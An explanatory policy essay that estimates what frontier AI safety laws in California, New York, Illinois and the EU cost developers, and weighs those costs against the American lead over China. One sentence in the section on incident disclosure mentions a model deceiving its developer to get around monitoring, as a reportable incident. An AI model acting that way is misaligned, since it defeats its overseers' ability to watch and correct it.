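# What safety rules cost frontier AI developers, and whether they could cost the United States its lead over China

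## The rules in question and what it means to cost them

Frontier AI safety rules are laws that put duties on the companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Depending on the law, a company must test its models for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan, protect the models from theft, or report serious incidents to the authorities. California enacted the first American law of this kind in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed. The European Union imposes comparable duties through its AI Act of 2024, and Congress has not yet agreed on a federal version.

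Opponents of these laws often argue that rules slow American companies in their competition with Chinese companies to build the best AI, and so could give China the lead. Supporters tend to agree that the laws should be judged by their effect on the American lead, but dispute that they could give it to China. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, promised that his federal bill would "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

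Testing the claim takes three numbers: what a rule costs, how large the lead is, and a rate of exchange between the two. The cost comes in money and in time. The lead comes in computing power, capability scores or months, and the measures disagree. The rate of exchange is the awkward one, since nobody can subtract dollars from months without it. Written out, a rule costs the United States its lead only if

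*D* + *rC* > *L*

where *D* is the months of progress lost directly to waiting, *C* is the extra money the rule makes a developer spend, *r* is the months of progress that each of those dollars would otherwise have bought, and *L* is the lead in months. (This holds China's own pace fixed. A published document that taught a Chinese developer something would shrink *L*, and a security duty that stopped a theft would protect it.)

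### What the laws require

The three state laws are similar. Each covers *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of each law's duties apply only to *large frontier developers*, companies that train such models and had more than $500 million in revenue, counting affiliates, in the previous calendar year. The terms below follow the California statute as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote that state's RAISE Act, and a comparison of all three laws in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The last column follows the EU's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice.

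| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Training compute | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁵, as a presumption |
| Revenue for full duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | No threshold |
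| Common core | Safety framework, transparency reports, quarterly summaries on internal use | Same | Same | Model evaluation, risk mitigation, documentation, cybersecurity |
| Particular to this law | Whistleblower protection | Registration every two years; share of the regulator's costs | Annual independent audit; annual registration; whistleblower protection | Compulsory adversarial testing |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, by severity |
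| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed the amendment that brought it close to California's law (Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

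Each state law centres on a safety framework, a written policy in which the developer explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, how it protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and how it handles the risks of using its models internally. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could lead to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The harm must come from a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

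The gaps in these laws matter as much for cost as their contents. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* points out that neither law explicitly requires any specific test. A developer summarises the assessments that its own framework provides for. Neither law imposes a waiting period before release. A developer may publish the transparency report on the day it releases the model, and can meet the requirement with a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model.

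The framework can still delay a release, because the state may fine a developer for breaking commitments in it, such as a promise to hold a model back until some safeguard works. But the developer chooses those commitments, and it may change them as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within thirty days.

Europe's rules go further. A developer must evaluate its model, attack it deliberately to find failures, and reduce the systemic risks it finds, and the European Commission may call on it to restrict or withdraw a model. The compute threshold is ten times lower. The fines belong to another order of magnitude as well: for a developer with €20 billion of turnover, 3% is €600 million, against $1 million to $3 million for a violation in an American state. A company that cared only about money would not spend much more on obeying a law than breaking it would cost, so the low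 American caps put a loose ceiling on what the state laws can cost a company willing to break them. (Loose, because violations can repeat, and because a lawsuit from an attorney general does damage that no fine measures.)

Congress could still override the state laws, though it had not done so as of early December 2026, and SB 53 yields to federal preemption by its own terms. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the main attempts of the past year, none of them a statute: a December 2025 executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, a White House framework in March, and a policy statement proposed by the Federal Trade Commission in July. In the House, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a draft that appeared in June. In July,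 Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

Trahan has since begun rewriting that bill so that it would displace only weaker state laws. She may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Quick passage looks unlikely. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, covers a Washington debate on 1 December at which a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate both doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year. The technology industry's representative expected some movement but wondered how comprehensive it would be. For now, therefore, the state laws are the ones whose costs need estimating.

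### Four kinds of duty

These laws mix duties that cost quite different things. It helps to sort them into testing, reporting and publication, security, and incident disclosure.

Testing means looking for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour, usually before release. It requires staff, computing power and outside evaluators, and is the most likely of the four to take time. The Illinois audit belongs here for budget purposes, although auditors will check whether the company has complied with the law and need not test the model. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of qualified auditors. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, safety researchers may never have run a formal audit, and the law bars any auditor with a financial interest in the developer.

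Reporting and publication covers frameworks, transparency reports, quarterly summaries and registrations. The cost is mostly staff and lawyers' time, and the worry is that a competitor might learn something. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity or national security, provided they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

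Security means protecting the weights. The state laws require a developer to describe its security practices and follow them, and the EU requires "adequate" protection. None of the four laws specifies whether the protection must withstand a lone criminal or a foreign intelligence service, and the cost depends heavily on which attacker is meant.

Developers disclose incidents after they happen, and the American definitions of an incident are narrow. Theft of model weights counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. An incident that causes no actual harm counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers can meet the basic duty with a form giving a date, a reason and a short plain description, so disclosure costs them almost nothing in an ordinary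 year.

Stronger proposals would add larger costs. Licensing would forbid a company to train or release a model without a government's permission, and a mandated pause would stop some class of work for a time. Other proposals fall between these and the present laws. Lau and colleagues write that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Trahan's redraft would require audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. New York already has something like a licence, since no large developer may operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement lists owners, addresses and contacts, and the act sets no safety standard for it.

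### Four kinds of cost

*Direct compliance cost* is the money a developer spends on staff, computing, outside evaluators, auditors and lawyers to meet a rule. *Delay cost* is how long a rule postpones the training, release or internal use of a model. *Organisational drag* is speed lost to approvals, legal caution and coordination, and it doesn't appear in compliance budgets. *Marginal cost* is the part of any of these that the developer would not have incurred without the rule, and only that part should be attributed to the rule.

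A hypothetical developer faces a rule that lists ten tests. It already runs nine of them before every release, which takes six weeks and costs $9 million. The tenth takes two weeks and costs $1 million, but can run alongside the others. Lawyers and report-writers cost another $500,000, and their sign-off delays each release by three days. The rule's marginal cost is therefore $1.5 million and three days per model. Adding up everything the rule mentions would give $10.5 million and more than six weeks, because that total includes the nine tests the developer already runs.

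The rule's marginal cost can change even if the rule does not. Suppose a rival starts skipping tests and, without the rule, the developer would drop half of its own to keep up. The rule now makes the developer keep $4.5 million of testing that takes perhaps three weeks, so its marginal cost is $6 million, plus a delay of a little over three weeks. A rule that only requires what developers already do is cheap while they would do it anyway. It becomes expensive when competition would otherwise have led them to cut back, which is also when it starts to protect anyone.

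A three-day wait before each release keeps the developer three days behind where it would have been, but the gap doesn't grow from year to year as long as work on the next model continues during the wait. Drag of 1% puts the developer almost four days behind in the first year and adds about four more days every year after that. A late release also need not slow research if the developer's own engineers can use the new model while the lawyers finish. A rule that restricted internal use could slow research.

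### Who pays

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers approximately five to eight companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A developer that passes the compute threshold but not the revenue one is exempt from the framework and the quarterly summaries, but must still provide a basic transparency report and give notice of any critical incident.

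Large developers already do much of what the laws require, and complying with three similar laws costs less than three times as much as complying with one. Latham & Watkins, a law firm that sells compliance advice and so has little reason to understate the work, tells clients that programmes built for California and New York will need only modest adjustments for Illinois and no significant new spending for more than a year.

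On paper, the duties also apply to foreign companies. Gluck notes that SB 53 is not limited to developers based in California, and New York's act covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state. A Chinese company above both thresholds could have to produce the same documents, though this would be hard to enforce against a company with no American office. According to Brookings, the Chinese government also requires its developers to register algorithms, moderate content and, for some models, undergo security assessments. Any effect on the race depends on the difference between the burdens on American and Chinese developers.

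### Rules on models and rules on uses

Some much larger cost figures concern a different kind of law, rules on the *uses* of AI. These bind the schools, employers, hospitals and banks that use it, as well as the firms that sell them the tools. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, aimed at automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, was one such law. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a lighter law based on notices. Many firms, including small ones, bear the cost of such rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argued in the December debate that inconsistent state requirements weigh hardest on small businesses. Keith reports that his examples included conflicting laws on age verification. The state frontier laws, by contrast, impose no obligations on companies below the compute threshold.

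Politicians increasingly make the same distinction. The National Governors Association wants Washington to oversee risks of national scope and the states to keep control over AI use in areas they already supervise, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would also leave in place state rules for deployers and users.

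Some cost estimates cover much more than the rules for frontier developers. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports a November 2025 calculation by CCIA's chief economist that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 were enacted. About $561 billion of the saving is extra tax revenue from businesses adopting AI faster, based on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Even if those assumptions are right, the total is poor evidence of how much a safety framework or an annual audit slows the few companies that train frontier models.

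## Calculations that set compliance cost against the cost of training

Between 2023 and 2025, two nonprofit organisations and a blogger each estimated what safety rules would cost the developers of frontier models. Each added up the cost of complying, divided it by the cost of training a model, and got 2% or less. In the inequality from the previous section, they were estimating *C*, the extra money a rule makes a developer spend. They said much less about *D*, the months lost to waiting.

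### A strict draft of the European law

The Future Society, a Boston nonprofit, published its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* in December 2023, when the EU's institutions were about to settle the text of the AI Act. To get an upper bound, the nonprofit estimated the cost of complying with the most demanding version still under negotiation, Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft.

Article 28b never became law in that form. It would have required a developer, before putting a model on the market, to show that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks and had involved independent experts in evaluating the model. The developer would also have had to write extensive technical documentation and set up a quality management system, meaning documented internal procedures for following the rules.

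The nonprofit estimated marginal costs, counting only the work the article would have added. Developers already attacked their own models to find failures and trained them to avoid harmful speech, and the nonprofit assumed they would continue.

For internal evaluation, it gave each model five extra full-time staff for three months. Three are operations and legal officers on €200,000 a year. Two are researchers on €424,906, the highest salary it could find, from an Anthropic job advertisement. A quarter of a year's pay for the five comes to

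3 × €50,000 + 2 × €106,227 ≈ €362,500

for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations. The nonprofit assumed that the work takes a third longer with every tenfold increase in training compute, so at 10²⁶ it lasts more than five months and costs about €644,000.

A basic external evaluation takes one month and costs about €92,000. This covers ten days of outside experts' time at $3,000 a day, a month's work from the equivalent of one and a half of the developer's own staff, and €30,000 in flat fees. Some models will fail and need a second evaluation. With a 10% chance of failure, the expected cost for a 10²⁴ model is €101,162. For a 10²⁶ model, the nonprofit assumed a stricter three-month evaluation and a 90% chance of failing the first one, which raises the expected cost to €410,201.

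Documentation and quality management add €360,000 whatever the size of the model. The Future Society took this from the European Commission's 2021 figures for high-risk AI systems, which were roughly €330,000 for a quality management system and €20,000 to €30,000 for documentation.

It then divided the total by the investment behind a model. For GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, it assumed 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips at $12,500 each, or about €289 million. As a check, it took 70% of the $400 million that OpenAI reportedly spent on computing and data in 2022, and got €259 million. Networking and other hardware added €124 million, a year of labour €41 million and electricity just under €2 million, for a total of €457 million. For other sizes of model, it scaled the hardware and electricity costs in proportion to compute and kept the labour cost the same.

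| Training compute (operations) | Investment per model | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Total compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.36 million | €0.10 million | €0.36 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €0.48 million | €0.14 million | €0.36 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
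| GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10²⁵ | €457 million | €0.51 million | €0.16 million | €0.36 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €0.64 million | €0.41 million | €0.36 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, training compute grows a hundredfold and investment 33-fold, while the cost of compliance grows only 1.7-fold. Compliance falls as a share of investment because a larger model needs far more chips but only somewhat more evaluation and the same paperwork. The slow growth of evaluation is an assumption, but even if internal evaluation had grown in proportion to compute, it would have cost €36 million at 10²⁶, less than 2% of the investment. Today's state laws start at 10²⁶, so 0.07% is the most relevant figure for them.

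The investment figure is easier to dispute because it charges the full price of the chips to one model. The nonprofit defended this by arguing that capital was the real bottleneck, since cloud companies often had no cluster large enough to rent out for such a run and developers had to buy their own chips. That may be right about who can enter the market, but a developer uses the same chips to train its next model or to serve customers. Charging the model only for the time it used the chips would give a much smaller denominator, and so a larger share for compliance.

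### A price for pre-deployment evaluations

In *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, compared the cost of compliance with a smaller figure, upfront training costs. It estimated that a law requiring developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them before release would probably cost less than 0.5% of that figure.

Its senior policy analyst, Claudia Wilson, published the main inputs two weeks later. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, put a high-quality set of evaluations at around $235,000. Such a set might include deliberate attacks on the model, automated tests, and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task (building a bomb, for instance) with the model's help. She divided the $235,000 by two estimates of training cost:

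- $191 million for Google's Gemini, leaving out staff, which gives 0.12%
- $78 million for GPT-4, which gives 0.3%

She also cited a forecast that training costs would reach $1 billion by 2027, at which point the share would be about 0.02%.

Wilson gave the $235,000 as a single sum and called her arithmetic "back-of-the-napkin math". She argued that it could be off by a significant factor without changing the conclusion. She is right on this narrow point, because the evaluations would have to cost eight times as much to reach 1% of her figure for Gemini.

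Wilson estimated that GPT-4 cost $78 million, while The Future Society estimated €457 million, or about $490 million at the exchange rate it used. Most of the difference arises because the larger figure includes the full price of the hardware and a year of salaries. The European compliance bill for GPT-4, about $1.1 million, is 0.22% of The Future Society's figure but 1.4% of Wilson's, a sixfold difference.

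### From a tenfold compute advantage to 9.8-fold

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a late 2025 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, converts the cost of compliance into a loss of computing power. It counts the duties that SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill have in common.

He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test publicly available models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, had yearly budgets of $5 million and $15 million. Large companies pay higher salaries than nonprofits, so he raised the $20 million total to $25 million. He guessed that training GPT-6, then a future OpenAI model, would cost between $25 billion and $75 billion. Testing would therefore add between 0.03% and 0.1% to the cost of training.

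Alexander asked some AI company employees whether this seemed right. They said most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, 1% of training costs. He expected safety advocates to ask next for third-party audits and a way to verify where chips are. For these he added "maybe another 1%", though he admitted he did not know the exact details.

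The last step is a division. Alexander put American computing power at ten times China's. If training costs 2% more and budgets stay the same, American developers can afford 1/1.02 as much of it:

10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8

An American company that could have trained a model ten times bigger than China's best can now train one about 9.8 times bigger. With only the first 1%, the figure would be 9.9.

Some of these inputs overstate the cost of the current laws. The large developers already run many of these tests, so the extra cost must be well below $25 million. Alexander also compared the cost of a full year of testing with that of a single training run, which makes the relative cost of testing too high for a developer that trains several large models in a year.

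He conceded that he might be wrong by a factor of ten, and that ten such rules might accumulate. Ten rules that each added 10% would double the cost of training and cut the American advantage from tenfold to fivefold. He compared this with the effect of chip exports. According to the essay, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculated that letting China buy advanced American chips would shrink the advantage from between tenfold and thirtyfold to about twofold. Safety rules would have to make training five times as expensive to reduce a tenfold advantage to twofold.

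### The same costs over other denominators

Alexander's range for the cost of one run looks far too high compared with the accounts Anthropic has since published in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October 2026, which a company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), and $7.3 billion in all of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026).

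That makes about $16 billion in eighteen months for all training runs, other research and service to customers, so no single Anthropic run in that period can have used $25 billion of computing. OpenAI may spend more. $25 billion is a believable price for a data centre in which a run takes place, and the European calculation used a similar method, but developers reuse data centres for later models.

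Developers of closed models rarely publish the cost of a single training run, and Anthropic's reported figures combine all of its runs with other research and internal use. For illustration, if a run costs $1 billion, the level in the forecast that Wilson cited, Alexander's $25 million is 2.5% of the cost of training. The tenfold figure that includes delay and complexity, $250 million, is 25%, which would reduce the compute advantage from a factor of 10 to a factor of 8.

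This calculation errs in the opposite direction, making the burden look too large by dividing by the cost of one model's final training run. A developer that had to find $250 million would take it from its whole research budget, which also covers small experiments, failed runs and researchers' salaries. That budget is the better denominator for judging the effect on the pace of progress.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Doubling that gives $11.9 billion a year, excluding salaries. The rest of the accounts give an upper limit on research spending. Revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion imply costs of $17.0 billion for the half-year. Subtracting $2.4 billion for serving customers and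 $3.2 billion for sales, marketing and partners leaves $11.4 billion for research and general administration, or $22.8 billion a year.

| Denominator | Amount | $25 million of testing | $250 million including delay and complexity | Tenfold advantage becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's run, high guess | $75 billion | 0.03% | 0.3% | 9.97 |
| Alexander's run, low guess | $25 billion | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.9 |
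| Illustrative run | $1 billion | 2.5% | 25% | 8.0 |
| Anthropic's research spending, first half of 2026 doubled, upper limit | $22.8 billion | 0.11% | 1.1% | 9.9 |
| Anthropic's research computing, first half of 2026 doubled | $11.9 billion | 0.21% | 2.1% | 9.8 |
| Anthropic's research computing, first half of 2025 doubled | $2.4 billion | 1.0% | 10% | 9.1 |

Alexander's 1% is roughly right if compliance cost is compared with a full year of research spending, which gives 1.1% to 2.1%. His low guess for one run, $25 billion, happens to be close to the most that Anthropic can be spending on research in a year. Doubling the half-year figure probably understates the annual total, because the company's spending is rising fast, and a larger total would lower the percentages further.

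The figures for 2025 show that the burden of compliance depends heavily on the developer's size. A year earlier, the same $250 million would have equaled a tenth of Anthropic's spending on research computing. A fixed cost of this kind could be a heavy burden for a company that has just passed the $500 million revenue threshold. But the American lead depends mainly on the leading developers, and for them the cost has been shrinking as a share of spending on research computing.

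Direct compliance costs are small relative to spending on computing by any of the three estimates, which range from $235,000 for one model to $25 million for a year. Compliance would have to cost about $119 million to reach even 1% of what Anthropic spends on research computing each year. That is nearly five times Alexander's testing budget, or about 500 sets of evaluations at Wilson's price. Frequent releases don't change this much, since ten models a year at the European rate for 10²⁶ operations would cost about $15 million.

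Everyone who made these calculations favours safety rules. The Future Society used its result to recommend stricter requirements than those under negotiation. The Center for AI Policy concluded that between AI safety and national security "there is no real tradeoff", and Alexander counts himself a safety advocate. Two of them chose cost assumptions that weakened their own case. The European memo used San Francisco salaries, and Alexander's essay used a budget above that of the two nonprofits. The large denominators, which anyone can now correct, and the treatment of time helped the case for safety rules.

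### Months priced as salaries

The European calculation's result, 0.07%, includes nothing for the delay that compliance could cause. Article 28b required a developer to comply before putting its model on the market. In the calculation, an external evaluation at 10²⁶ operations takes three months, and nine models in ten need a second one of the same length, for an average of 5.7 months. The nonprofit counted only the fees and salaries of those involved, €410,201. Unless the developer could fit the evaluations in during training, the finished model would sit unreleased for much of that time.

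Wilson's $235,000 figure has a similar gap. She suggested that Congress could allow a release only if the model passed certain tests or the developer added suitable safeguards. Her figure covers testing the model, but not repairing one that fails or the weeks in which customers can't use it.

According to Anthropic's accounts, its computing for training, research and internal use cost at least $33 million a day in the first half of 2026. A rule that halted all of that work for one day would therefore cost more than Alexander's testing budget for a year. Most delays don't halt it, because work on the next model continues. But a rule that did could be expensive, since even a short stoppage would cost as much as hiring a great many evaluators.

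Alexander alone made an allowance for delay, through his factor of ten. It rests on a guess by an unstated number of unnamed employees, and it rolls delay, staffing and complexity into one figure, so nobody can tell how many days of waiting it covers. (Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon, objected that friction limits how fast a company can move and does not act like a tax; Alexander replied that his factor already included it.)

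It is also unclear how to apply the guess to other cases. If the employees had a fixed sum of $250 million in mind, it would be a heavy burden for a smaller developer, though such a developer has fewer staff and may get approvals faster. If they meant 1% of the cost of any run, compliance for a $1 billion run would cost $10 million in total, less than the $25 million that Alexander allowed for testing alone.

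## Official impact assessments and estimates of compliance hours

Governments also estimate what rules will cost, usually before a rule takes effect, in a document called an impact assessment. For a rule that mainly demands paperwork the method is simple. Officials list the duties, estimate how many hours they take, and multiply:

cost = number of companies × hours per company × hourly wage

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, goes through an assessment that California commissioned of its new privacy rules. The rules cover ordinary businesses that handle personal data, so the totals don't apply to frontier models, but the example shows where each number comes from.

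One duty was to assess the risks of handling sensitive data. After talking to people in the industry, the state's economists put the work at 120 hours per business in the first year. They used a wage of $56.40 an hour, the average for a clerical worker ($25.91), a compliance officer ($42.67) and a lawyer ($100.61). That gives

120 × $56.40 = $6,768 per business

The economists did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law would have to do this work. They estimated first-year costs of $89 million if a quarter of them did, $177 million if half did and $354 million if all did, then averaged the three to get $207 million. They assumed each later year would cost 15% to 30% of the first year's total.

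Rinehart objects to the averaging. He also thinks the wage is too low, because many small businesses would hire consultants. At $148 an hour, a rate he took from a website that collects contract prices, the same 120 hours would cost $17,760.

There are few frontier developers, and their number is roughly known. The hourly cost of labor is uncertain by perhaps a factor of five, from a salaried lawyer's pay to an expensive outside lawyer's fees. The hours are harder to estimate because they depend on how much documentation a regulator asks for and how much of it the company already has.

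### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed requiring frontier developers to report to it every quarter (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal carried out an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. It applied to any American company planning a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that the state laws now use, and to owners of very large computing clusters.

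A company would email BIS a notice of what it planned to do in the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have thirty days to answer them. The questions would cover the company's training plans, who owned the model weights, how the company protected them, and how the model had performed when testers attacked it. The company would have fourteen days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one if BIS asked. A company with nothing new to report could say so.

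BIS estimated that these duties would take new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. It did not break the hours down by duty or convert them into dollars. It expected "between zero and 15 companies" to exceed the thresholds. Dividing 5,000 hours among 15 companies gives about 333 hours each, the figure that most critics attacked.

An average of 333 hours per company is the lowest that fits the BIS estimate, because the total is fixed and fewer companies would mean more hours each. With five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby group, mistakenly described 333 hours as the most that BIS expected any company to need.

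The whole industry's 5,000 hours would cost about $503,000 a year at $100.61 an hour, the California assessment's wage for lawyers. That is about $33,500 for each of fifteen companies. At $500 an hour, an illustrative rate for outside lawyers, the total would be $2.5 million. The proposal also added no waiting time, because a developer had to tell BIS about a planned training run but did not need permission to start it.

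### What the industry said

Trade groups told BIS that its estimate of 333 hours was far too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had surveyed its members and listed the people who would have to contribute to each report: those who run the computing infrastructure, build the models and test them, the business teams that forecast customers' demand for computing, and the lawyers who support them all. It asked for one report a year instead of four.

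CCIA (2024), the technology trade group behind the earlier $600 billion estimate for overriding state laws, wrote that the figure "vastly underestimates" the work. It wanted reports once or twice a year and sixty days to answer questions. SIIA (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association, made the same objection, citing its members' experience. According to Rinehart, TechNet, another technology trade group, did too.

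The list of teams is a good reason to think that 333 hours could be too low. If twenty people each spent a day on every quarterly report, they would use 640 hours a year. But the Chamber, CCIA and SIIA gave no estimate of their own, although some companies could have made one. BIS had sent developers a compulsory survey on the same subjects in January 2024, and any company that answered it would have had some idea how long it took.

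The trade groups also had a reason to stress the burden, since they were asking for fewer reports. Other commenters wanted more reporting. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recommended expanding the quarterly reports, adding a confidential channel for workers and setting up a registry of chips.

Rinehart cites an estimate of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. It comes from outside the docket, from Peko Wan, the chief executive of Pundi X, which helps shops accept payment in cryptocurrency. Her company does not train frontier models, so this is an outsider's guess. At $500 an hour, her upper figure would pay for about 1,630 hours, five times the official average.

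The disagreement over the 5,000 hours was never resolved, because without quarterly reports there are no actual hours to compare with that figure. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the proposal as unfinished in November 2024. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025, and Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls the order "now-repealed".

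### What California counted

When California's legislature considered SB 53, its analysts estimated what the bill would cost the state. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from August of that year, gives these main figures:

- about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards for the state Justice Department, to pay for eight staff and outside consultants
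- $2.5 million to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the same bill proposed

The analysis includes the cost of running a courtroom, about $1,000 an hour, but no figure for the developers. That is normal for a fiscal analysis, which legislators use to see how a bill would affect the state budget, but it makes the $2 million a poor guide to the cost to companies.

The estimate was also for a stricter version of the bill, from August, which required independent audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators then dropped the audits, cut the maximum fine to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to cases that result in actual harm.

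The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) repeated the August cost estimates for the final text. It still included the cost of the Justice Department reviewing incident reports, although the bill now sent them to the Office of Emergency Services.

New York's law makes developers pay a share of the regulator's expenses, so the state's costs affect them more directly there. If New York's office also cost $2 million a year, and five to eight companies split the cost equally, each would pay $250,000 to $400,000. For some companies, that could exceed the salaries of the people who write the reports.

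### Where €400,000 and 17% come from

People arguing about the cost of AI regulation often cite two European figures: up to €400,000 per system, and up to 17% of the cost of developing one. Both come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act and the supporting study it commissioned.

Most of the €400,000 is the cost of a quality management system, which The Future Society also used in its own calculation. The supporting study estimated that setting one up costs up to €330,000 and maintaining it costs about €71,000 a year. A company needs only one quality management system, however many products it sells, so describing the cost as "per system" is misleading if it sells more than one.

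The 17% figure comes from a notional AI product that costs €170,000 to develop. Meeting all the proposed requirements would add about €29,000. The estimate assumes the company did none of the required work before, so a company that already tested its product and kept records would pay less.

Both figures are for systems the Act classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Lawmakers added separate duties for general-purpose models after the Commission's 2021 proposal, so the 2021 assessment could not have estimated the cost of those duties.

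The percentage is especially unsafe to apply to frontier models. For a training run that costs $1 billion, 17% would be $170 million, while the €29,000 behind that percentage would be about 0.003%. Neither is an estimate of what a frontier developer pays, and the gap between them shows that the original figure is a poor guide to compliance costs for a product thousands of times more expensive.

The Commission has since tried to reduce the burden. It proposed the digital Omnibus, a package of amendments whose AI part became law in 2026, and estimated that the package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That total also covers changes to rules on data and cybersecurity, and the main relief on AI is a delay to the rules for high-risk systems, so the €5 billion does not measure what the Act costs companies that train frontier models.

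### Language models as compliance officers

Rinehart wanted an alternative to official guesses. He asked three AI systems, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, to act as the compliance officer of a company covered by a rule and to estimate the hours it would need. For the Commerce proposal, their first-year answers were:

- ChatGPT: 280 hours
- Grok: 380 hours
- Claude: 1,140 hours

Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, later applied the same method to New York's RAISE Act and estimated that compliance would take between 1,070 and 2,810 hours in the first year and between 280 and 1,600 each year after. The AI models produced these estimates from the bill's June 2025 text, which was stricter than the current law. That text required regular outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

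The table converts these hours into money. The last column compares the higher cost with $500 million, the revenue above which a developer now must meet New York's full set of duties.

| Estimate, per developer | Hours a year | Cost at $100.61 an hour | Cost at $500 an hour | Higher cost as a share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal, official, 15 companies | 333 | $34,000 | $167,000 | 0.03% |
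| Commerce proposal, official, if only 5 companies | 1,000 | $101,000 | $500,000 | 0.10% |
| Commerce proposal, lowest model estimate | 280 | $28,000 | $140,000 | 0.03% |
| Commerce proposal, highest model estimate | 1,140 | $115,000 | $570,000 | 0.11% |
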